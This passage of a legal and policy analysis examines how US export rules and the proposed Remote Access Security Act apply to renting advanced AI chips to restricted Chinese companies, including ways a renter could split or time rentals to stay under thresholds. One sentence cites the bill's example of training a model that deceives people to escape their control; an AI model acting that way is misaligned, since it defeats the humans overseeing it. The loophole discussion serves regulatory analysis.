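A different section of the EAR, 744.23, has required a licence since 2023 for exports of advanced chips "for an entity" that is a restricted company. BIS gave the example of a Chinese-headquartered cloud provider in a third country, which would own the chips itself. In the preamble to the November rule, BIS said the phrase also covers a restricted company that buys the chips indirectly, or that is the exclusive or primary (more than 50 percent) remote user of a data centre's computing capacity.

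BIS maintains that section 744.23 has always had this meaning, a claim Morrison Foerster calls contestable. If S rented 1,001 of M's 2,000 chips, on BIS's reading the chips would be for S, much as if the chipmaker had shipped them to S. If S rented 700, it would have 35 percent of M's capacity and pass the test.

Section 744.24 sets its threshold as an absolute amount of computing power, and section 744.23 sets its threshold as a share, so a rental can cross one without crossing the other. In the table, M has its 2,000 H100s in Malaysia and another 400 at a linked site in Indonesia. The last row describes a different, smaller company.

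| What S rents | Aggregate TPP | S's share of the data centre | Over 12 million (744.24)? | Over 50 percent (744.23)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s in Malaysia | 11.08 million | 35% | No | No |
| 700 in Malaysia and 100 in Indonesia | 12.67 million | 35% and 25% | Yes | No |
| 758 in Malaysia | 12.00 million | 38% | Yes | No |
| 1,001 in Malaysia | 15.85 million | 50.05% | Yes | Yes |
| All 600 H100s of a small operator | 9.50 million | 100% | No | Yes |

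At data centres with more than about 1,500 H100s, S would reach 12 million TPP before it reached half of the capacity, while at smaller ones it would reach half first. The 50 percent test seems to have no minimum size, so a company with eight chips and one Chinese customer could fail it. The cheapest way for X to stay within both limits is to rent a modest share of several large data centres.

S's share depends on whether M counts all its installed chips or only those in use. If only 1,200 of M's 2,000 chips have tenants, S's 700 make up 58 percent of the chips in use but 35 percent of those installed. BIS referred to the data centre's "computing capacity", which suggests the installed total. On that reading, M can lower S's share by buying more servers.

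Steptoe is worried about bare-metal rentals, in which one customer has a whole physical server to itself. It says the test depends on who is the exclusive or primary user of "the item". If the item is the server and not the data centre, S would fail the test by renting a single bare-metal server. The passage that Holland & Knight quotes from the preamble refers to the data centre's capacity, so renting one server may not be enough to fail. But BIS introduced its examples with "e.g.", which leaves room for others.

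The exclusion for recommender systems is in section 744.24, and the law firms do not describe it as applying to the older section 744.23. The shopping app with 1,500 of M's chips would have 75 percent of M's capacity, so M might file the right report, qualify for the exclusion, and still need a licence under section 744.23.

### A licence for shipments to five countries

The rule also adds a traditional export control. Exporters now need a licence to send covered chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, with an exception for American companies and their subsidiaries. BIS says that chips sent to these countries are more likely than normal to be diverted to someone else. The National Law Review notes that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips before the rule, far out of proportion to the size of their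 economies. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser.

The chipmaker needs a licence to ship servers to R in Singapore, and R needs one to send them on to M in Malaysia. Neither needed one before. BIS will decide case by case, considering how well each country enforces export controls and how closely it works with BIS. An application from M's supplier could therefore fail because of the Malaysian government's record.

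This requirement supports the control on use, because BIS can now ask about remote users before M receives a chip, and could make approval conditional on M refusing restricted users. In Germany, where shipments to a local operator don't need such a licence, BIS depends entirely on the supplier's checks.

The five-country requirement does not apply if the company that finally receives or uses the chips has its headquarters in the United States, or if its ultimate parent does. The exporter must instead report each month's transactions by the first business day of the next month. According to the National Law Review, the report must include the parties and their ultimate parents, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

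If an American cloud company built a data centre beside M's, it could therefore fill it with B200s without waiting for a licence, while M waited for approval of each shipment. This difference helps American companies compete, and it also reflects the fact that US officials can investigate them more easily. Section 744.24 still applies to them, so if S asked the American company for 334 B200s, the company would need a licence to supply them, just as M would.

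Holland & Knight also reports a new licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for transactions that involve only certain preapproved entities. The UAE is not among the five countries that BIS names in its summary of the rule, and Steptoe, Katten, Morrison Foerster and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer list the same five. According to Steptoe, when BIS decides applications, it presumes approval for most shipments to Country Groups D:1 and D:4, whose members already needed licences for these chips, but it excludes the UAE from that presumption.

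The exclusion would be pointless unless the UAE was already in one of those groups. Exporters therefore probably needed a licence for the UAE under the older control, and the November rule probably restores that requirement on less favourable terms. If so, Holland & Knight is right that shipments to the UAE need a licence, but wrong to call the requirement new. The other accounts do not confirm the firm's reference to preapproved entities, and a supplier with a customer in Abu Dhabi would need to check the text of section 742.6 before relying on that reference.

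## What changes when the transfer is a service and not a share

BIS brought rentals under export control by treating a new use of a chip as a transfer of the chip, which fits a service into rules written for goods. It is harder to fit a service into rules about share purchases, and comparing X's options shows why. In the table, S acts for X in every move except the hosted model.

| X's move | Event a regulator could review | Who acquires | Measure of size | How long it lasts | Can the acquirer pass it on? | Remedy |
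|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buying 30% of M | Closing of the share purchase | S, with X behind it | Percentage of shares or votes | Until S sells | Yes, by selling the shares | Block the purchase or order S to sell |
| Buying M's 250 servers | Change of owner | S | Number of chips, or TPP | Working life of the servers | Yes, by selling the servers | Refuse a licence; later, penalties or an order to sell |
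| Leasing a hall with its chips | Signing of the lease | S, as tenant | TPP installed in the hall | Term of the lease | Only if the lease allows subletting | Forbid the lease or make M end it |
| Renting chips by the hour through R | M's contract with R, S's account with R, or each log-in | R, S or X, depending on the test | TPP available at one time, or chip-hours over a period | While the account is open | Yes, many times over | Close the account |
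| Calling a hosted model | Opening of the account, or each request | The account holder, or whoever gets the answers | Requests, or amount of text | While the account is open | Yes, by relaying the answers | Close the account |

A share gives X influence over a company that still owns the chips, while an asset purchase gives X the chips themselves. Export control law continues to apply to each chip as an item, whoever owns it. A rental changes the ownership of neither M nor the chips, but X keeps whatever it made with them.

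The share purchase is the easiest to police. Officials can delay it before it closes, and anyone with the share register can see its size. If officials let it through by mistake, they can still order S to sell, and M's other owners get their company back. President Trump's order against HieFo came 20 months after the purchase, when the business could still be sold.

Closing an account is much quicker than a forced sale. HieFo had 180 days to sell, whereas M could lock X out the same day. But closing the account only prevents future use. If officials found S's rental after 20 months, X would already have its weights, and nobody could order it to return the computing it had used.

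Washington also can't close an account in Malaysia, so it has to put pressure on M, mostly through M's need for more chips. CM Trade Law points out that BIS can put a foreign company on the Entity List for acting against US interests even if it has broken no US law, and compares the effect to a "secondary sanction", a penalty on outsiders for their dealings with a target. That threat is much stronger against an operator that wants to grow than against one that already has all the chips it needs.

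### Finding an event in a rental

If S rents through R, a regulator could review the arrangement at any of three points. M's contract with R is easy to find, but it shows only a Singaporean-owned reseller. S's account with R is much more informative, but M isn't a party to it. X's log-ins come closest to actual use, but there could be hundreds a week.

Whether a service counts as one transaction or many also affects whether M is liable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that the November 2026 rule depends on what a company knows "at the time of the transaction". Suppose M signs a year's contract with R in January, believing that R's customers are hospitals, and learns in March that one of them is S. If each month of service is a new transaction, M needs a licence from March. If the whole year is one transaction, M lacked the relevant knowledge when it signed. BIS would presumably argue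 for the monthly reading, since M would otherwise benefit from finding out late. A share sale rarely raises this question, because the buyer's identity matters most on the day of the sale.

Contracts already running when the rule took effect involved no new event. BIS gave operators 90 days to get a licence for these, but WilmerHale observes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition the licence would lift. M would therefore be applying without knowing exactly what it is otherwise forbidden to do.

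Regulators could treat the download of the trained weights as something like a closing date for a rental. The AI Diffusion Rule came close to doing this. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* (2025) explains that the rule controlled the weights of certain models and presumed that certain rentals would lead to an unauthorised export of them. BIS has since removed that control. Even if BIS restored it, it would not cover a customer that rents chips to run a model it already has, for example to write malicious software, and never downloads any weights.

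The identity of the acquirer is just as unclear. When BIS wrote the AI Diffusion Rule, it recognised that different companies might own a data centre, guard the building, own the servers, control the log-ins and use the computing power, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). M fills the first four roles itself, but it would not be unusual for five companies to fill one each. None of those companies would change owner when S started renting, so a screening law that applied only to changes of ownership would not cover the arrangement.

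### Why percentages don't carry over

Holding more than half of a company's votes matters because somebody with 51 percent can usually outvote everyone else and decide what happens to all 2,000 of M's chips. A customer that rents 51 percent of the chips has no say over the rest, and one that rents 30 percent can use its 600 chips as freely as if it had rented them all.

The percentage also depends on the size of the operator, which has nothing to do with what X gets. Five percent of a data centre with 20,000 H100s is 1,000 chips, more than the whole of a data centre with 600. Nvidia's reported cap of 49 percent on Chinese customers has this flaw. If the cap counts chips, the larger operator could rent them 9,800 H100s, with an aggregate TPP almost 13 times BIS's limit of 12 million. The smaller one would have to stop at 294, far below the limit.

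Share ownership can be measured on a single day, but use of computing has to be measured over a period. If S rented all 2,000 of M's chips from January to March and none afterwards, it would have rented 100 percent of the capacity for the quarter and 25 percent for the year. A regulator that measured by the year would let X have the whole data centre to itself for three months.

BIS nevertheless uses a percentage, half of a data centre's capacity, in its reading of the older section 744.23. This is a defensible way to judge why the chips were shipped, because an operator that gives most of a new hall to one customer probably bought the chips for that customer. It is a poor measure of how much computing the customer received.

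A percentage limit can work for computing hardware when a company counts its own chips. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, American and certain allied companies with a general authorisation to build data centres abroad would have had to keep at least 75 percent of their controlled chips in the United States and certain allied countries. Each company could have checked this against its own inventory, and a customer couldn't have changed the result by adding a reseller.

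### Splitting a rental among resellers

A quantity limit avoids the problem of operators' different sizes, but X can try to get around it by splitting its order. Suppose M rents its 2,000 chips in lots of 500 to R and three other resellers, and S rents all four lots from them. Each lot has an aggregate TPP of 7.9 million.

The split doesn't change the legal total. Indirect access counts under the rule, so M is providing 31.7 million TPP to a restricted company, well over the limit. But M's records list four Singaporean-owned customers, none large enough to attract much attention. If the split works, it does so by keeping M from knowing that the restricted company is getting the access.

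Splitting the order among unrelated operators is more effective, because each of them can stay under the limit with an honest set of books.

R could do the assembling by renting 700 H100s from each of four unrelated data centres and selling S all 2,800, with an aggregate TPP of 44.3 million, under one contract. Only R and S would then know the total, but R wouldn't possess any of the chips, and the rule applies most clearly to companies that possess them. If R ran the four sites as one pool, they would arguably be "linked data centers" and BIS could add their TPP together. They probably wouldn't be linked if R just gave S four sets of log-in details.

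Share rules deal with splitting by adding stakes together. British law does this for people who are acting together, and the suspended Affiliates Rule does it for all listed owners. Both depend on every shareholder of M appearing somewhere in the records of one company. No single record lists everyone who sells computing time to X. A government could create one by making operators report their large customers, but it would still depend on R reporting S truthfully.

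### Capacity and cumulative use

X wouldn't need to split anything if it were willing to wait, because the 12 million limit applies to computing capacity and not to how long that capacity is used. A chip's TPP divided by 16 is the number of 16-bit operations it can do per second, in trillions. For an H100, that is 15,832 ÷ 16, or 989.5 trillion.

758 × 989.5 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second

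× 86,400 seconds ≈ 6.5 × 10^22 a day

× 365 days ≈ 2.4 × 10^25 a year

These are peak figures, and a real training run gets less because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. At peak speed, 758 H100s would pass that number in 154 days but do less than one percent of it in one day. A capacity threshold treats a one-day rental and a 154-day rental of those chips alike.

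The AI Diffusion Rule's allowance of 26.9 million TPP per customer per calendar year limited shipments, not use. Chips that arrived in one year would still have worked in the next, so a customer that used the full allowance for three years would have had about 5,100 H100s running at once.

A limit on actual use would count chip-hours. The annual allowance could be 6.64 million chip-hours, which is equivalent to renting 758 H100s for a year. S's three-day rental of all 2,000 of M's chips would use about 2 percent of the allowance and need no licence. Renting 757 chips for three years would use nearly the whole allowance every year. To cover newer chips as well, BIS could multiply the hours by each chip's TPP.

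The annual allowance would have its own loophole. S could use up one year's 6.64 million chip-hours on M's 2,000 chips between mid-August and the end of December, then start on the next year's allowance on 1 January, giving X about 277 uninterrupted days on the whole data centre. A rolling 12-month total would prevent this but would be a little harder to administer.

The best argument for limiting capacity is that people can know it in advance. A chipmaker deciding whether to ship servers to M in November can ask how many chips M will provide to restricted companies, but neither can know how many hours those companies will use by the following autumn. A capacity limit also restricts how fast a customer can compute, which matters if the worry is a large cyber operation that lasts a weekend. A combined rule could keep the capacity limit for large rentals and add an hours limit to catch long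 ones. The hours limit would give BIS a measure much closer to what X can train, though billed hours are not an exact measure of the operations X performs, because a customer can pay for chips and leave them idle.

### Adapting share rules to services

A screening law applies when somebody acquires control. To cover rentals, it would have to count the right to use a given amount of computing power as something that can be acquired. The British test for assets already does much of this. It would let a regulator treat a leased data hall and an hourly rental as the same kind of transaction in different amounts.

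The House-passed Remote Access Security Act is instead based on access. According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), the bill covers a foreign person who uses an item over a network from a different location. If X flew its engineers to Malaysia to work at terminals in M's building, their access would arguably not be remote, yet X would have the same right to use the chips and would get the same computing and weights.

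The objection to a right-to-use test is that it is too broad, since nearly every business has a right to use someone else's computers. The dispute over the Remote Access Security Act shows how hard it is to narrow such a rule by type of service. IAPS distinguishes infrastructure, where the customer rents machines and runs its own programs, from platforms, where the provider manages more of the system, and from finished software. The Senate's bill covers only infrastructure, so X could avoid it by training its model on a managed platform. The House text appears to cover finished software too, which could give BIS authority over access to AI models in general. Narrowing the rule by quantity looks more promising, because a rule that applied only above a set amount of advanced computing would leave out a company that rents accounting software, whatever the type of service.

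Duties would also have to last as long as the contract. BIS has partly moved towards this. Greenberg Traurig separates the November rule's controls on shipping chips from its restrictions on their use abroad, and National Law Review advises suppliers to look for changes of use after delivery. The January 2026 policy on sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the buyer to run "rigorous" customer checks to prevent unauthorised remote access. The buyer can only prevent that access if it keeps checking after the chips arrive.

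An honest operator can breach the rules without changing anything it does. Suppose T, the French company, is training its own model on 1,000 of M's chips, and a Chinese group buys T in the eighth month. T immediately becomes a restricted company, and M would have to notice, then apply for a licence or cut T off in the middle of a training run. French officials could have reviewed the purchase, but nobody would have asked them to consider T's rental contract in Malaysia. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that existing contracts may not give operators the information or protections they need, and tells companies to work out how much revenue an interruption would cost them. Requiring customers to report a change of owner within, say, ten days would be fairer to M than expecting it to find out by itself, and would give an honest T time to ask for a licence.

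A share rule traces owners, whereas a service rule has to trace who benefits. Legal 500 says operators should ask who the contractual customer is and who ultimately benefits from the computing. BIS used similar language in its 2025 statement on AI training, which concerned weapons and military-intelligence uses. The statement covers Americans who perform "any contract, service, or employment" that they know may assist the training of models "for or on behalf of" companies headquartered in a D:5 country. That test doesn't depend on who owns the customer, so it could apply to work for T if T was training a model for X.

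Benefit may have no end point, unlike ownership, where the chain of companies stops at somebody. If T sells its finished model to fifty companies, all of them and their customers benefit from M's chips. A regulator could stop the chain early by counting only the company that directs the training or receives the weights. That would cover X when it orders a model from T, but not a Shanghai bank that subscribes to T's translation service. A restricted company could get a good deal of value from the excluded uses, but the narrower test is still better because M could ask T who directs the training and who receives the weights, and somebody could later check the answers against the contracts.

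Limits on resale would deal with the problem of knowledge more directly. A rule could ban R from reselling to restricted companies, cap the number of resellers in a chain, or require every reseller to disclose its customers. BIS has so far relied mostly on warning signs. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* quotes guidance that counts it as one if a customer that itself rents out computing "does not or cannot affirm" that its users are not headquartered in China. R could affirm this, and the chipmaker would then have to decide whether to believe R.

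These objections to resale limits are inferred from how the business works, not from a published study. Resellers often earn their margin by knowing customers that the operator doesn't. If R had to give M its customer list, M could approach those customers directly and take R's business, so honest resellers would have good reason to resist. R could report its customers to BIS instead, but BIS would have few ways to check a list from a Singaporean company with no American staff.

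Resale is also hard to define. A firm that rents ten of M's chips and uses them to run medical software for hospitals is selling computing time inside a product. If the rule counts that as resale, thousands of ordinary software companies become intermediaries. If it doesn't, R could put a simple program in front of M's chips, call it a product, and go on selling S the same computing power. A quantity limit could exempt the medical firm, but R could still argue that it uses its 800 chips to provide a product. A regulator would probably have to ask whether the customer can run its own programs or train its own model, regardless of what the seller calls the service.

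## Whether US law already covers computing as a service

An hours limit or a ban on resale would bind M only if BIS had the power to impose it. BIS gets its powers over exports from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Freshfields explains that the Act authorises the President to control the export, reexport and in-country transfer of items, meaning goods, software and technology, and that the President has delegated that power to BIS. An hour of computing time is not an item, so to regulate a rental under the Act, BIS has to show that the rental involves the export, reexport or in-country transfer of one.

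### Is a new use of a chip a transfer?

BIS relies on the Act's definition of an in-country transfer, which, like the EAR's, covers a change in an item's end use or end user even if the item never moves. BIS has also long restricted what people may do with American goods after delivery, for example by requiring a licence to use them in certain missile programmes. Section 744.24 makes large rentals to restricted companies another such use, so M makes a transfer when it starts renting 800 H100s to S. This applies even though M is Malaysian, because the Act also covers transfers by foreign persons.

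WilmerHale sees the rule as an apparent expansion of BIS's authority, from exports of chips to a service that non-US persons provide, and doubts that the Act supports all of it. The argument against BIS is that M's chips run customers' programs for a fee both before and after S arrives, and only the customer changes. If serving a new customer counts as a change of use whenever BIS writes a rule against that customer, the word "transfer" has hardly any limit. A Malaysian laboratory with a controlled American microscope could then be making a transfer each time it examined a sample for a client in Shanghai.

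BIS could answer that S is a new end user because S decides what the chips run, but this would contradict the 2009 advisory opinion. It would also leave little reason for a threshold of 12 million TPP. Restricted companies already needed a licence to receive even one advanced chip, so if every tenant were an end user, S would have needed a licence to rent even one.

The Act also covers some services separately, by letting the President control US persons' activities connected with six subjects, including missiles, chemical and biological weapons, and foreign military intelligence services. M isn't a US person, and renting out chips isn't on the list. A court could infer that Congress decided which services to cover and chose to leave the others uncontrolled. Friling Law's *When Digital Access Becomes An Export* (2026) points out that the rules on military goods treat performing a defence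 service for a foreign person as an export, whereas the EAR's definition covers shipments, transmissions and releases of technology or source code.

BIS's authority is better for some rentals than for others.

| Situation | Does BIS have a shipment to regulate? | Does the use or user change? | Support in the 2018 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chipmaker ships new servers to M, knowing that S will rent them | Yes | Yes | Good |
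| M starts renting S chips that it already owns | No | Arguably | Disputed |
| M continues a rental to S that began in 2025 | No | No | Weak |
| X rents chips in Virginia | No | Arguably, but not in a foreign country | Very weak |

The first row is an ordinary export control, because BIS is refusing to let a chip leave for a use it objects to. That control would survive even if a court rejected everything else, and it would still hurt an operator that needs new chips every year. The third row may explain why BIS threatened operators with "future export restrictions" if they kept serving existing Chinese customers without a licence. BIS clearly can restrict M's next shipment, whether or not it has power over a rental that is already running.

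### BIS had asked for a new law

BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act before it issued the rule. WilmerHale takes this to mean that BIS thought it needed Congress to change the statute. In the House debate (*Remote Access Security Act*, Congressional Record, 2026), the bill's sponsor, Mike Lawler, likewise said that "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items". Gabe Amo, speaking for the Democrats, said more cautiously that current laws "do not explicitly cover" remote access and that the bill would give BIS statutory authority.

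The bill suggests that BIS lacks this authority now, but it doesn't settle the question. Agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm a power they think they already have, because a clear statute helps them avoid a lawsuit. IAPS, which supports the bill, describes it as clarifying BIS's authority, while the law firm Baker McKenzie writes that it would expressly expand that authority. Courts also tend to give little weight to what members of a later Congress think an earlier one meant. BIS's own letters from 2009 onwards are better evidence against its authority, since companies planned their businesses around them.

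### The Remote Access Security Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* would end the argument about transfers by letting BIS control remote access separately. The bill would add "remote access" alongside "export", "reexport" and "in-country transfer" throughout the 2018 Act, including the parts on licences, penalties and enforcement. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026), after a 51 to 0 vote in committee.

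The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced, has the same title but is much narrower.

| | House text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything under US export jurisdiction | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Whose access | Any foreign person | Governments, companies and people of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Means of access | Any network connection | Cloud infrastructure services |
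| Where the user is | Anywhere except where the item is | The same, but also outside the United States |
| What the Commerce Secretary must find | Use "could pose a serious risk" | Use "has demonstrated a serious risk" |
| Expiry | None | Ten years after enactment |

The Senate bill's list of countries, which includes Hong Kong and Macau as parts of China, is much shorter than Country Group D:5. A Cuban company is restricted under the November 2026 rule but would not be a "foreign person of concern" under the Senate bill. However, the bill's definition covers companies "located" in a listed country as well as those with headquarters there, so T, the French company, might come under it through a branch office in Shanghai.

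The finding of risk could matter more in practice. The House text would let the Secretary act because a Chinese developer might one day train a dangerous model, while the Senate wording seems to require some evidence that the risk is real. The bill's examples include training a model that makes it substantially easier to build a biological weapon, automates cyberattacks or deceives people to escape their control. The list is not complete, but a rule against a Shanghai retailer forecasting its sales would be hard to fit on it.

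The House text also covers access on a "negligent" basis, though it leaves the standard for criminal liability unchanged. Freshfields interprets this as requiring that a person was at least negligent about the fact that somebody was remotely accessing the item. A provider could be negligent about who its customers are, but the term is harder to apply to the customers themselves, since someone in São Paulo who edits photographs on a website has no idea whose chips the site uses.

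Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, seems to have had the wrong text in mind when he told the House that the bill defined remote access as access by foreign persons of concern from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. He also gave examples of weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance that match the Senate's. The text the House was about to pass contains neither the list of countries nor the examples. A court using the debate to determine what Congress intended would have to treat his speech with caution.

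The main argument for the bill is consistency. Representative Bill Huizenga told the House, "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". In a statement from the Office of Senator David McCormick (2025), Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat, argued that countries shouldn't be able to get around export bans by using servers over the internet. FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, makes the same case. The argument is weaker for H200s, because BIS may now let X buy them.

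Opponents can fairly say that the bill gives BIS very broad power and leaves the limits until later. As Freshfields notes, it doesn't specify which countries or items BIS should control, so a company can't tell from the bill whether it will need a licence. Supporters can answer that BIS might regulate only large rentals of AI chips, as it did in November. But the House text would allow a later administration to go much further without returning to Congress. It requires the Commerce Secretary to keep two committees informed of planned regulations but specifies that BIS does not need their approval. The Senate bill's ten-year expiry would at least force Congress to review the power, and the bill also requires a public report within a year on costs, privacy and licensing delays.

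The bill was not law on 18 November 2026, when WilmerHale published its account of the rule. In July Freshfields had given it a "meaningful chance" of passing, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Baker McKenzie thought the Senate might approve it by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can stop. The bill lapses if it hasn't passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. An earlier version from September 2024 stalled in the Senate. The November rule may have made the bill less urgent, although a company that wants the rule overturned would probably prefer the bill to fail.

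### BIS's claim about the past

BIS reads the phrase "for an entity" in section 744.23 as having included the 50 percent test for remote users since its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) took effect on 17 November 2023. If that reading is right, some rentals had been illegal for years before the later November rule.

Suppose a supplier sold 600 H100s to a small Malaysian operator in 2024, knowing that S had agreed to rent them all. On BIS's reading, the supplier broke the law by shipping them without a licence. The 2018 Act allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transaction, so the penalty could reach $36 million if the chips sold for $18 million. WilmerHale reports that BIS tells companies in this position that they "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure", that is, report their own violation in the hope of a lower penalty.

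BIS's reading of the word "for" has some support. If a builder fits out a shop to a tenant's specifications, people would say the work was for the tenant even though the landlord owns the building. An operator that orders 600 chips because S has already agreed to rent them has, in a similar sense, bought them for S. BIS can also point to the Federal Register text of its January 2026 policy on sales to China, which required buyers to prevent "unauthorized remote access". That term included access by people barred under the part of the EAR that contains section 744.23, which suggests that BIS already thought some remote access needed permission. But the condition applied to buyers who held their chips under a licence, so "unauthorized" may only have meant outside the terms of that licence.

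Lawyers have several reasons to doubt the claim. The National Law Review points out that the 2023 rule did not expressly state that "for an entity" included delivering computing power as a service. When BIS issued that rule, it asked the public how it should respond to Chinese companies' use of rented computing, which suggests it did not think the rule had already banned much of it. In 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, including the restrictions on models that would have limited rentals to Chinese customers. Companies could reasonably have concluded that most rentals were legal.

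Most published accounts of the law reach the same conclusion. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that, before November, US export controls did not bar data centres from offering remote access to customers in places that couldn't receive the chips. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) says only that the earlier rules "arguably did not prevent" it. Some scepticism is reasonable because law firms have clients who may owe penalties, but Freshfields wrote in July 2026, months before BIS made its claim, that US controls did not generally prohibit such rentals.

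A supplier that ignored BIS's 2025 warning about AI training for Chinese companies would have a weaker defence than one that sold chips in 2024. But that warning concerned weapons and military-intelligence uses, while BIS's new claim covers any restricted company that was the main user, including civilian businesses such as a supermarket chain.

BIS's case is strongest where a Chinese company effectively ordered the chips and the operator did little more than look after them, and much weaker where S was one customer among several and happened to pass 50 percent. Either way, BIS would have to show that the supplier knew whom the chips were for. This is unfair, because a supplier that asked careful questions in 2024, wrote down honest answers and relied on the usual reading of the law would be easier to punish than one that asked nothing.

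Deciding whether to disclose is therefore difficult. A company that reports itself largely accepts BIS's reading, which no court seems to have endorsed. If it stays silent, it risks penalties until the time limit runs out, generally after five years, so late 2028 for the earliest shipments. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider whether to raise concerns during the comment period.

### Computing rented inside the United States

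The November 2026 rule appears to leave out data centres in the United States, since a chip in Virginia has been neither exported nor transferred within a foreign country. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Restricting Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) describes the control as one on "non-U.S. data centers". The Bureau of Industry and Security uses the phrase "data centers, wherever located" once in the preamble, but its summary of the same document describes the new restrictions as applying to exports, reexports and transfers to "overseas data centers".

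The gap exists because BIS chose to treat a rental as a transfer, and BIS could not close it by rewording section 744.24. Either version of the Remote Access Security Act could close it, at least for some items. Both cover foreign users who are in a different place from the item, such as an engineer in Shanghai who logs in to chips in Virginia. For anyone who thinks X shouldn't be able to rent 2,000 advanced chips anywhere, closing the gap is now the best reason to pass the bill.

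An American operator is still a US person, so the parts of the 2018 Act that cover services can apply to it. If it knew that X was training a model for Chinese military intelligence, it could need a licence for its own support, even though its chips had never left the country. Whether a licence is needed therefore depends mostly on what the operator knows about X's purpose if the chips are in Virginia, and mostly on how many chips X gets if they are in Malaysia. A supermarket chain from Shanghai, for example, could rent 10,000 H100s in Virginia without a licence but would need one for 758 in Malaysia.

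In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring US cloud infrastructure providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. Providers would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. Commerce could have restricted some accounts, but for most customers the proposal required identification, not a licence. The rule would have been useful against R, which would have had to identify S to resell an American provider's computing time.

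Commerce based the proposal on emergency economic powers, not on the 2018 Act, so it didn't have to argue that a rental was an export. The proposal drew on two executive orders. The reporting duty on AI training came from President Biden's order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. Trump did not revoke the other order, which he had signed in January 2021, at the same time, so the identity checks may still have a legal basis. Commerce had not issued a final rule before the revocation, and it appears not to have issued one since. An American provider can therefore choose how closely to check a foreign tenant, within the limits of sanctions and the duties on US persons.

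The Cloud Security Act takes a lighter approach and relies on voluntary reporting of suspected misuse. A provider that noticed S's account running day and night from Shanghai could tell the government without a rule requiring it to. Officials would mostly hear from conscientious companies, and a reseller in R's position would have no reason to report its best customer. Officials could still learn from voluntary reports which patterns to look for, but the reports would not settle whether the government may stop a reported rental.

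### What a court or Congress would have to decide

Law firms' accounts of the rule up to early December 2026 mention no lawsuit against it. One reason may be that suing is difficult. The 2018 Act exempts BIS's work from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that companies normally use to challenge a regulation. A company could argue that BIS has acted entirely outside its powers, but courts seldom accept that. It could also wait until BIS penalises it and then challenge the rule in its defence. M would risk its supply of chips by doing this, and an operator that needs BIS licences every year has good reason to avoid a dispute with the agency.

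If a case did reach a court, the judges would have to decide whether renting the same machine to a different customer counts as "a change in the end use" of an item. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court held that judges must interpret statutes for themselves and not defer to an agency merely because its reading is reasonable. BIS would therefore have to persuade the court that its reading is correct, although judges are often reluctant to second-guess the government on national security.

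The claim about 2023 depends instead on what BIS's own regulation meant. Under *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), courts can defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous regulation, but not if that reading unfairly surprises regulated parties. BIS would struggle to meet that condition, given its advisory opinions and the 2023 request for comments. BIS could therefore win on its power to regulate rentals from November 2026 and still lose every case about earlier shipments.

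Congress could settle whether the government can regulate future rentals by passing either version of the bill, and would then have to decide how broad to make that power. The bill's wording could also affect older cases. Suppliers accused over shipments in 2024 would cite the final text in their defence if it described control of remote access as a new power, while BIS would cite it if it said Congress was only confirming what the 2018 Act already meant. Neither version addresses past rentals, so Congress would probably need to add a sentence if it wanted to protect companies that had relied on the advisory opinions.

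## How much computing power restricted companies obtain through intermediaries

The case for giving BIS power over rentals is much stronger if Chinese companies rent a great deal of computing. Cloud companies could probably work out the amount, but they don't publish the figures. In *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, ChinaTalk reports that none of the four major American providers would tell it what share of their computing served companies based in China. Researchers have to work from press reports, tender documents, customs records and company accounts.

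### The 60 percent estimate

IAPS estimates that reported rentals could add at least 60 percent to China's advanced computing in 2026. The estimate relies on a total of about 670,000 H100-equivalents, which the post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) calculates from press reports of Chinese companies' rentals. One H100-equivalent is the peak speed of one H100 on 8-bit numbers. By this measure a B200 counts as about 2.5, compared with 2.3 by total processing performance (TPP).

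King treats 670,000 as a lower bound, but also as the most likely figure if the reports are accurate. For her upper bound of 9 million, she starts with the 20 million H100-equivalents that chip companies sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. She subtracts sales to China and to companies that don't rent out computing, which leaves 16 million, and then what American AI laboratories use, which leaves 11 million. The rest of the reduction seems to come from sorting through buyers she cannot identify individually. The 9 million covers all the computing that anyone in the world could rent, so it would be China's share only if nobody else rented any.

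IAPS does not state what it compared the 670,000 with, but 670,000 is 60 percent of about 1.1 million. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Diversion and resale* (2026) that China had bought legally or made a similar number, 1.2 million, by the end of 2025. If IAPS used a similar base, it left out the 660,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled. Including them would bring China's total to about 1.86 million, and rentals would add 36 percent to that.

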